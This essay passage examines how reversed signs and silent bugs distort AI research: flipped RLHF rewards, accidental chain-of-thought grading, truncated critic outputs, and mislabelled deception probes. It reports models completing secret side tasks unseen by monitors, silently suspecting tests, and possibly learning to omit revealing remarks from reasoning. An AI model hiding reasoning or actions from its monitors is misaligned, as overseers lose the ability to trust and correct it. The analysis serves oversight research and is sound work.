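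After training, only 2.5% of the sentences in GPT-2's summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in human-written ones. The researchers concluded that the raters, who wanted to work quickly, were choosing whichever summary copied from the article. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The raters' preference did have some merit, since 29 of 30 copied summaries were accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on example summaries. But if the researchers had reported only the raters' choices, readers would have thought that GPT-2 wrote better summaries than people.

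### A flipped sign in 2019

The same OpenAI project had a more dramatic error in another task, in which the researchers trained GPT-2 to continue a piece of fiction in a cheerful way. They rewarded continuations that people would find positive, and subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from ordinary language. Without this penalty, a model can find strings of nonsense that score well. It is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

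While reorganizing the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI's researchers explain that a reversed reward normally makes a model write gibberish, but this bug reversed the KL penalty as well. The two flips could combine as follows. Let r be the score for cheerfulness and k the penalty, so that training should maximize r − k. Flipping the sign of the whole expression gives −r + k, which rewards the model for drifting away from ordinary language. If the penalty also has the wrong sign, the two errors cancel for the penalty and the expression becomes −r − k, with only the cheerfulness score reversed.

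The table applies this to three kinds of text, with invented numbers. In each of the last three columns, training favours the text with the highest value.

| Text | r | k | Correct code (r − k) | Whole reward flipped (−r + k) | Penalty flipped too (−r − k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Obscene and fluent | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

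The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. With the sign of the reward reversed, the model quickly learned to write only such text. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented this.

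Nobody published a false conclusion because of this bug, since anyone who read a few lines of the output could see the problem. The bug would have been much harder to notice if the raters had been marking down something subtler, such as slightly overconfident medical advice, because the model would still have written well while giving bad advice.

### Reasoning that the graders could see

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or has realised that it is in a test. To keep those signs reliable, developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there. If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may stop cheating or only stop mentioning it, and someone reading the reasoning can't tell which.

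In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases a model that judges which outputs are preferable set the reward, so the reward could have depended on the wording of the reasoning. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons.

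This was not the first such incident. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, lists two others in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

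Redwood thinks somebody could have found the 8% error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of the examples contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones contain none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would very likely miss the smaller error, because at a rate of 0.01% a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including an affected example. To find that error, Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in a large number of episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

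Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's reasoning has become less informative. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining the model's internal workings showed it suspecting a test, without writing this down, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests.

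But neither finding shows that the training error was responsible. Opus 4.6 had the same error and did not show the same ability in SHADE-Arena, so the error alone does not explain the rise well. On a second test of secret tasks, Mythos Preview did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding information in the exact wording. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents aren't the main reason. The models sometimes reason in their ordinary output, where training does apply pressure, and what they learn there may carry over to the chain of thought.

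The problem continued in later models. According to a news item on Webull, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had leaked reasoning into the reward, and that new controls should bring this below 0.1%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company would notice everything that goes wrong. He cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. Anthropic found this only during a large review of past tests, which it began after problems at OpenAI.

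OpenAI made a similar mistake and investigated the consequences in more detail. It built a system to detect when graders had been given a model's chain of thought, ran it on past training, and found that this had happened with several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes in the affected part of training. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

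OpenAI's researchers had two main reasons to think that little harm was done. Seeing the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of how much the chain of thought reveals about a model's behaviour stayed fairly steady through the affected stages. They had a better test for a smaller change of this kind, because they retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the same result on that measure. They did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

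Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the episodes the faulty grader scored, and lost reward only in those. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. So few episodes would barely change an average, but training runs are so large that they might still teach the model to leave these remarks out. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed this kind of remark at perhaps 3%.

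OpenAI also deliberately graded the chain of thought in experiments, usually on more samples than the accident had affected, and several properties of the reasoning did not change. This is useful evidence about those properties, but grading might still affect rare remarks about the model's goals, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test something closer to that. Redwood also notes that some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on evidence the company did not share, so they won't persuade readers who suspect OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence.

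How much the errors matter depends on what someone wants to learn from the reasoning. Redwood expects a model would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, so a monitor that looks for dangerous actions should work about as well as before. The errors matter more to a researcher who reads thousands of transcripts, finds no mention of bad aims, and concludes that the model has none. A company that has graded the chain of thought, even by accident, has weaker grounds for that conclusion.

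### An output limit that deleted one side's work

AI models that write software often write its tests too. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, asked whether a second model improves those tests more if it comes from a different company. This matters for AI oversight because models from the same company may share blind spots.

Otterson measured the quality of the tests with mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch. A model from Anthropic wrote the first tests. Then a critic, either the same Anthropic model or one from OpenAI, saw the faults those tests had missed and wrote more tests to catch them. No model graded another's work, because running the tests showed whether they caught each fault.

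The first analysis found 217 faults that only the OpenAI critic had caught and none that only the Anthropic critic had caught. If the critics were equally good, which one caught each of these faults would be like a coin toss. The p-value, the probability of a result this lopsided in either direction, would then be 2 × (1/2)²¹⁷, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

The p-value was so small because a setting in the experiment's software limited the Anthropic model's replies to 16,000 tokens but set no such limit for the OpenAI model. The Anthropic model wrote much longer replies, and some hit the limit. The software rejected these incomplete replies, credited them with no faults caught, and logged reasons that seemed unrelated to length. The calculation correctly ruled out chance as an explanation for the 217 to 0 result, but it could not show whether the Anthropic model was a weaker critic or the software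 had thrown away its work.

Otterson raised the limit, added a check for cut-off replies and reran the affected parts. The score was now 5 to 0, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. This was above the 0.05 threshold he had set in advance.

The effect disappeared partly because most of the original evidence was dropped, not only because the new runs contradicted the old ones. Of the original 217 faults, 32 came from one program, where the two critics tied after the repair. The other 185 came from a program that Otterson left out because he couldn't get a valid new result after four more attempts. So for about 85% of the original evidence, we know that the old measurement was faulty but not what a sound one would show. In three of the four remaining programs, both critics caught nearly everything, which left little room for either to do better.

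A second experiment gave both critics identical sets of starting tests. This time the OpenAI critic did better, catching 17.8 percentage points more of the remaining faults (95% interval 3.9 to 34.7). A single run accounted for 39 of its 66 extra catches. In that run the Anthropic model had again hit the output limit, which was now 32,000 tokens. The new check flagged the run, and Otterson counted it as a failure of the Anthropic setup. That is reasonable for someone choosing a tool, since such failures would affect them, but it makes the result weaker evidence about which model is the better critic. Without that run, the OpenAI critic's lead is smaller but remains. The bug had therefore greatly exaggerated an effect that may well exist, but had not reversed it.

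Automatic checks had already caught several other silent errors in the study, but they missed this one because a rejected reply looked like an ordinary event. The error was found during a critical review of the finished analysis, which examined why those rounds had failed. Otterson points out that the new check covers only the Anthropic model, so the software still wouldn't detect a reply cut short by OpenAI's servers.

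### A disclosed error that changed less

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026 that changed its estimates by up to 20% but did not reverse any conclusions. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it from about 230 tasks by fitting a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer.

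The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. METR's old code penalized large values of β (regularization), which made all the curves a little too shallow.

A shallower curve raises the estimated time horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, and the fitted curve passes through that point. The curve falls to 50% at 8 hours if β = 1, but at 11.3 hours if β = 0.8. For a weak model that completes only 20% of two-hour tasks, the same change in β reduces the time horizon from 30 minutes to 21. In METR's real data, the penalty also tended to raise the estimates for strong models and lower them for weak ones.

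The mistake therefore made the newest models look more capable than they were. It also made progress look somewhat faster, because it affected the figures for earlier models less. This is the less dangerous direction for an error in a safety measurement, since it would have left readers too worried about the newest models rather than not worried enough.

The correction is also small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported, which often spans half to twice the estimated time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on this measure at the time, the corrected estimate was about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts it by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them are probably genuine. The set has so few long tasks that the choice of tasks can affect the result more than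 this bug did.

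## Signs and labels in interpretability studies

Interpretability researchers use a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, to try to work out what it is computing. One hope is to catch a model that lies, or that behaves well only when its input looks like a test, since its outputs are poor evidence in those cases. Activations come without labels, so a researcher who finds a promising direction among them still has to decide which end to call "deceptive" and which "honest".

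### What swapped labels do to a probe

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight and adds the results to a constant, which gives the score w·h + b. Suppose a positive score means "deceptive". To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from answers with known labels, y = +1 for deceptive and y = −1 for honest, and looks for the weights w and constant b with the lowest total loss. In logistic regression, a standard method, the loss for one answer is log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))).

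Now suppose somebody swaps the labels, so that every y becomes −y. The loss depends only on the label multiplied by the score, so the probe (−w, −b) has the same loss on the swapped labels as (w, b) had on the correct ones. If (w, b) was the best probe for the correct labels, then (−w, −b) is the best probe for the swapped labels.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the correct probe have weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −0.5.

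| | Activation h | Correct probe | Probe trained on swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deceptive answer | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | −2 |
| An honest answer | (0.25, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| The honest answer after steering | (1.25, 0.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 |

A probe trained on swapped labels classifies honest answers as deceptive. If the test labels come from the same mislabelled file, the two errors cancel, and the probe's accuracy and AUROC are as high as a correctly trained probe's.

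The last row of the table involves steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. A team that wants a more honest model subtracts half of the vector it has captioned "deceptive". Because of the swap, that vector is (−2, 1), so the team is adding (1, −0.5). This pushes the model towards deception, raising the correct score from −1 to 1.5. The score from the team's own probe falls from 1 to −1.5, so the steering seems to have worked. Finding the mistake requires checking the model's behaviour.

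Behaviour is an imperfect check, though. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that the direction that best separates two classes can differ from the direction in which activations move when the property changes. This can happen when the property is correlated with other features. A direction that classifies well may therefore steer badly, and a steering test with no effect is weak evidence about the sign.

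A surprising steering result doesn't prove that somebody swapped the labels. When Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview with vectors for positive emotions, the model took more destructive actions, and vectors for negative emotions had the opposite effect. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the signs are right but the names are misleading. The vectors come from stories about characters with a given emotion, so they may have picked up the kind of situation the character is in. A character with a clear path and the tools to follow it acts decisively, while a paranoid one stops to check. This is plausible, but it is easy to find a situation that fits a result after seeing it. Peiris proposes a test that applies the emotion vectors to episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. If the vectors barely activate, a monitor built on them would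 miss that behaviour.

Even a correct sign can confuse someone who reuses a vector. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, in which the "plus" prompt looks like ordinary use and the "minus" prompt looks like a test. If the vector is computed by subtracting "minus" from "plus", as the notation suggests, a high score means that the model is treating the prompt as ordinary use. A reader could assume the opposite from the paper's title. Someone who made that mistake and subtracted the vector to make a model treat prompts as ordinary use would instead push it towards treating them as tests, and might record unusually good behaviour as normal.

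### A method that cannot find its own sign

Labels are hard to get when people don't know the right answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe for truth without labels. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for each version. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then turns each activation into a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

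Training minimises (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when one of them is near zero, which rules out answering 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the question is whether cats are mammals, and the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". The first term of the loss is 0 and the second is 0.01. The mirror probe, which gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", has the same loss, so training does not favour the correct probe over the reversed one.

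The original formula slightly favours low probabilities. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the formula's second term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. A probe that has to give the same output every time does best at 0.4 rather than 0.5. This bias can't determine the sign, because it applies whether or not the low numbers belong to false statements. The paper uses a symmetric version of the formula that removes the bias.

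CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy, a choice that requires the correct answers. On this measure CCS averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the model's own answers after a correction for its bias towards particular words. Keeping the higher score slightly inflates a useless probe's accuracy, since random guessing on 400 questions would average about 52% rather than 50%. More seriously, it can hide a reversal. A direction that is right 80% of the time on one dataset and 20% on another would score 80% on both.

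Choosing one sign in advance takes only a few questions with known answers. If a probe is right 70% of the time, a majority vote over 25 such questions picks the wrong sign about 2% of the time. Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the sign without known answers. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side that the joined statement falls on is then the "false" side. They say this is possible in principle, and it depends on the model handling "and" correctly.

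All of this assumes that the direction tracks truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe achieves the lowest possible loss by tracking that property. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie-review prompts. Many CCS probes learned to distinguish the two words perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance.

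Another of their experiments shows how this can reverse a sign for part of a dataset. The prompt described Alice, an anti-capitalist who names the topic of a text correctly unless it is a company, in which case she deliberately gives the wrong topic. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer instead of the right one, but the probes did fairly well on other topics. A researcher who set the sign by overall accuracy would get it right for most texts and wrong for companies. The sign could also be wrong if people set it on questions they can answer and then use the probe on questions they can't.

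Later work has made CCS more stable but hasn't removed the sign ambiguity. Schouten and Bloem replace its iterative training with an eigenvector problem, which has an exact solution, so the result no longer varies with the random start. But if v is an eigenvector of a matrix, so is −v, and someone still has to choose the sign. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds measures of whether a CCS probe stays consistent when a statement is reworded with the opposite polarity.

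### Removing a component

Researchers also study a component of a model by ablating it (removing it or setting it to zero) and running the model again. The sign of the result is easy to misread because the result describes the model without the component. If a word becomes less likely after the ablation, the component was making that word more likely.

The blog post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* applies this to a small version of GPT-2. It uses sparse autoencoders to rewrite the model's activations as a longer list of features that are easier to interpret, then removes features to see what changes. In one test, the prompt says that every expression in the programming language Lisp begins with an opening bracket, and the model has to supply what it ends with. GPT-2 gave a closing bracket a probability of 42.2%. Removing a chain of features related to brackets reduced this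 by 42.2 points, to roughly zero, so the chain had been promoting the closing bracket. Removing an equal number of other features reduced it by only 3 points, so the large drop wasn't just general damage.

The opening bracket's probability rose from 1.7% to 34.3%. Part of this rise could reflect other tokens becoming less likely, because probabilities add up to 1. The three most common tokens containing a closing bracket lost about 62 points between them. If the remaining tokens had shared those points in proportion to their earlier probabilities, the opening bracket would have reached only about 4.5%. So the chain seems to have been suppressing the opening bracket, at least relative to the alternatives.

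The post's diagrams show words in blue and red boxes under each feature. The caption originally said these were the words most promoted and most suppressed by ablating the feature. A reader asked whether this was inverted, because the blue words matched the names the author had given the graphs. The author agreed and changed "by ablating that dimension" to "by that dimension". The plotted data and the conclusions didn't change, but anyone who had relied on the old caption would have mistaken promoted words for suppressed ones, and vice versa.

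The arrows in the same diagrams still show the effects of ablation. A blue box marks a word that the feature promotes, while a blue arrow points to a later feature that becomes stronger when the first one is removed. Both conventions are stated correctly, but readers have to switch between them within one diagram. In a safety study, the same confusion could lead someone to delete a component that prevents harmful answers, believing that it causes them.

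### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the Othello-GPT research, a different choice of labels changed the conclusion, although nobody had swapped any labels. Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

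To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not use a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A linear probe reached up to 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

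This is because the model plays both black and white. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then c = m × t, where +1 means black. When the turn passes to the other player, t changes sign, and so does m for every disc that hasn't been flipped.

| Player to move | Disc | t | m | c |
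|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe given m and t can only compute a score of the form αm + βt + γ. The scores for the two black discs must be positive, and they sum to 2γ, so γ must be positive. The scores for the two white discs must be negative, and they also sum to 2γ, so γ must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is probably how the original nonlinear probes succeeded.

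The 75% is also a weak result, because about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that researchers should always compare a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple information allows, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The floor here is about 76%, so the black-and-white probe had learned essentially nothing about colour.

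This was a choice of variable, not an interpretation bug. "Black" meant black throughout, the error rates were correct, and Li and colleagues had shown that editing the representation they found changed the model's moves in the expected way. Nanda and colleagues say their results add to the earlier ones and do not contradict them. The mistake was to draw a conclusion about how the model represents the board from the fact that no linear probe found the colours.

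That conclusion mattered because many interpretability methods assume that models store features as directions. In *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, an informal account of the work, Nanda writes that a truly nonlinear representation would have made him notably more pessimistic about the field. He noticed the pattern when he found a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, with the colours reversed on alternate moves. A probe trained only on black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns once he flipped its output.

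Nanda and colleagues then checked the new labels by steering. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to change the owner of a disc and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without steering and 0.12 with the earlier, more complicated method. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that they learn the board.

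A linear probe for deception may score poorly because the model represents a closely related concept that groups the examples differently from the researcher's labels. A poor score alone therefore does not establish that the model has no such representation.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe can have the correct sign when researchers train it and the wrong one later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on Google's Gemma 3 to separate factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite answer to every question. After a few exchanges, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones.

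The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the team retrained it with opposite-day examples included, which required it to separate true from false under both instructions. They then tested it on longer scripted conversations, including one in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked for general science questions, but its true/false classifications reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation.

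The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but staying at 95% on general facts. A lie detector based on this probe would have classified the false answers as true. Testing the detector on general knowledge during the conversation would not have exposed the fault, because the probe kept the right sign on those questions. The test questions have to be about the same subject as the suspect answers.

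CCS also often scored at or below chance on questions about the conversation. Burns and colleagues had earlier found that CCS stayed accurate after a misleading introduction that cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. But they noticed that an introduction with correct answers had similar effects, so the test may not have measured how well CCS resists false information.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues made a vector that pushed the model towards answering "yes" in an empty conversation, but the same vector pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the vector worked much as it had in the empty one, so a vector that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

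The team tested only a few conversations and hasn't established the mechanism, but they suspect role play. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the probe's sign switched back and forth as the model changed sides. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. If they are right, the model may have a steadier underlying variable, as in the Othello case, such as what is true for the character it is playing. A probe for that variable might keep its sign throughout a conversation, but it would not detect when the character is wrong.

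## Why reversed results escape notice

Researchers tend to look for bugs when a result surprises them and to stop once the result seems right. This habit, known as selective scrutiny, makes them less likely to find a bug that turns a surprising result into an expected one than a bug that does the opposite.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

Particle physicists have long worried that researchers stop looking for bugs once a result matches expectations. In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow describes a common routine in which a physicist compares a new result with accepted theory or earlier experiments, looks for a bug if they disagree, and keeps fixing things until the agreement is acceptable. Barlow objects that the search ends when the numbers agree, rather than when the physicist honestly believes that no substantial errors remain. Klein and Roodman,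 in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes the same habit in computing, where a researcher who expects a change to improve a system readily accepts an improvement but inspects every step of the experiment if the system gets worse.

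The historical evidence is suggestive but weak. Klein and Roodman took about 80 measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, and compared each one with the average that physicists accepted at the time and with the modern value. The measurements agreed better with the old averages (χ² = 131) than with the modern values (χ² = 250), where a higher χ² means more total disagreement. But they concede that experiments sharing a flawed technique would produce the same pattern. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, adds that the big shifts came with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that new techniques caused them rather than psychology.

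A 2004 study observed scientists in three leading molecular-biology laboratories as they discussed 165 experiments. According to a summary by journalist Regina Nuzzo, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Worries grow about repeatability of scientific studies* (2015), the scientists blamed the method for 88% of the unexpected results and gave the expected ones little or no scrutiny. This shows that they looked harder for errors when a result surprised them, though they may have been right to blame the method, since failed experiments often do have faulty methods.

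### An experiment on job applicants

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested the idea directly. Applicants for research jobs at the World Bank read about six real trials of a teaching method, all of which had found benefits, and then analysed data from an invented trial. The data dictionary explained that a test score of 99 meant the score was missing. Treating the 99s as real scores made the method appear to help pupils in one state and harm them in another, by about 0.15 standard deviations each, when the true effect was about zero in both. The researchers randomised whether each applicant encountered the false benefit or the false harm first.

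Among applicants who had shown they could run a regression, 7.8% of those who first saw the false benefit noticed the problem immediately, compared with 8.8% of those who first saw the false harm. This was the only comparison the researchers had planned, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.61). They later added a comparison using the answers for the other state. The two comparisons combined gave a difference of 1.4 percentage points, which means surprise raised the detection rate by 18% (p = 0.051, or 0.028 in a one-sided test).

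I'd be cautious about the 18%, but detection was clearly low, with about nine in ten applicants missing the bug whichever result they saw. Even a contradiction hardly helped. Among applicants who saw the false harm first, only 0.5% noticed the problem when the other state then showed a benefit of about the same size. But these applicants were taking a test and had no stake in the teaching method. A researcher who gets an embarrassing result has months to investigate it, so surprise may do more to help people find bugs in real research.

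### What selective scrutiny does to the surviving bugs

Suppose researchers run 10,000 analyses, and the true effect lies in the expected direction in 90% of them. A bug reverses the sign of the result in 2% of analyses, regardless of the true effect's direction. Checking catches 80% of the bugs that produce a surprising result and 5% of those that produce an expected one.

| | Truth is as expected | Truth is surprising |
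|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Bugs that reverse the sign | 180 | 20 |
| How the reversed result looks | Surprising | Expected |
| Bugs that checking catches | 144 | 1 |
| Bugs that survive | 36 | 19 |

Before any checking, 1,160 results look surprising, of which 980 are correct and 180 (15.5%) are bugs. Of the 8,840 results that look expected, only 20 (0.2%) are bugs. A researcher with time to check one result is therefore better off choosing a surprising one, which is about 70 times as likely to contain a reversal. Checking cuts the number of reversals from 200 to 55, but the share that hide a surprising truth rises from 10% (20 of 200) to about a third (19 of 55).

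*Error detection bias in research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that published articles should contain more errors when their results match expectations. Reversals in this example follow the opposite pattern. After checking, 3.5% of surprising results are still wrong, compared with 0.2% of expected ones. The post's prediction works better for bugs that change the size of an effect but not its direction. If such bugs are equally common in both kinds of result, more will survive in the expected results, because researchers check those less. Reversals are more common when the truth itself is surprising. Researchers report 1.9% of surprising truths backwards, compared with 0.4% of expected ones.

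These figures depend on invented rates, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Change | Share of surviving reversals that hide a surprising truth |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Equally thorough checking of all results | 10% |
| Expectations are right 70% of the time | 67% |
| Expectations are right 99% of the time | 5% |
| Bugs are twice as common when the truth is surprising | 51% |
| Detection rates from Ferman and Finamor (9.2% and 7.8%) | 10% |

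The overall bug rate does not affect the share if it is the same for both kinds of truth. With the detection rates from the experiment, selective scrutiny hardly matters, but 182 of the 200 reversals go undetected. If those rates are typical, poor checking in general is a much bigger problem than biased checking.

The example also assumes that checking never damages a correct result. Barlow's routine makes this doubtful, because someone who keeps adjusting an analysis until it agrees with theory may change something that was already correct. If this happened to 5% of the 980 correct surprising results, another 49 would disappear, and the share would rise from 35% to 65%.

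### When "safe" is the expected answer

Now suppose each analysis tests an AI system, and 90% of the systems are safe, as their developers expect. The 19 surviving bugs that hide a surprising truth each let a dangerous system pass, and the other 36 each make a safe system look dangerous.

The real share of unnoticed bugs that hide danger could be higher, because bugs that lose events, such as one that truncates a grader's input, can only hide harm. If every bug were of this kind, all the unnoticed ones would hide danger.

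Ferman and Finamor raise a similar concern about placebo tests, in which economists look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. The researcher expects and wants to find nothing, so a bug that produces nothing looks like confirmation that the method works. A developer who tests a model for dangerous behaviour shortly before release is in much the same position. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied what people expected, not what they wanted.

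Exact expectations make wrong results easier to notice. In interviews for *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026), one data worker described a query that returned 200 users when the right number was 207. The gap came from a systematic error in assigning users to channels. Someone who had expected "a couple of hundred" users would have missed it. An expectation that a model will "rarely" give harmful answers is just as vague, because a measured rate of 1% would satisfy it even if the true rate were 10%.

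Researchers who expect danger have the opposite bias. A team that builds a test to show that models deceive people will probably suspect the test if the model behaves honestly, but may check only casually for bugs if the model seems to deceive. The study of models that learn to mislead people may be an example, since its shortened stories were noticed only when another group tried to build on the work. False alarms also do harm, because they can delay a useful system, send money to the wrong defence and make people less willing to believe the next warning.

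A false alarm gives the developer a strong motive to look for the bug. Whether anyone checks a passing result depends on who reads it, and a critic of the company may check it very carefully. A bug is most likely to go unnoticed when the developer and its critics both expect the result it produces.

### Do the known cases fit?

Surprise started the search for the error in many of the known cases, including the reversed political scale and the German school study, but it often wasn't enough. The school researchers had an explanation for their first odd result, and Chang's protein structures stood for five years even though other biologists doubted them. This pattern is closer to the weak effect that Ferman and Finamor measured than to the 80% detection rate in the worked example.

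Known cases are harder to use for testing whether bugs behind expected results survive, because the theory predicts that people rarely find these bugs. Suppose readers examine the 55 surviving reversals and catch them at the same rates as before. They will find about 29 of the 36 that look surprising and one of the 19 that look expected. The public record will then contain 30 cases, nearly all of them surprising results that turned out to be wrong. In 18 of the 25 reversals still unknown, the reported result will look expected but the correct one will be surprising.

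The hospital programme for COPD seemed to help patients, as its designers had hoped, but they found the swapped codes within a year. So real checking is probably less biased than 80% against 5%, although a handful of cases is too few to estimate a rate. A proper test would take a random sample of results and check the expected and surprising ones equally thoroughly.

### Blind analysis

One remedy is blind analysis, which hides the results from researchers until they have finished checking their work. In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter proposed in *Nature* that other sciences adopt it from physics. Their definition, which Christensen quotes, requires researchers to have "all programmes and procedures debugged" before they see the relevant results.

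The simplest method adds a secret random number to the result. A particle physicist who commented on the LessWrong post used it in a thesis. The program added the same unknown number to the estimate every time it printed it, so the physicist could see when a change to the code changed the result, but not whether the result was surprising.

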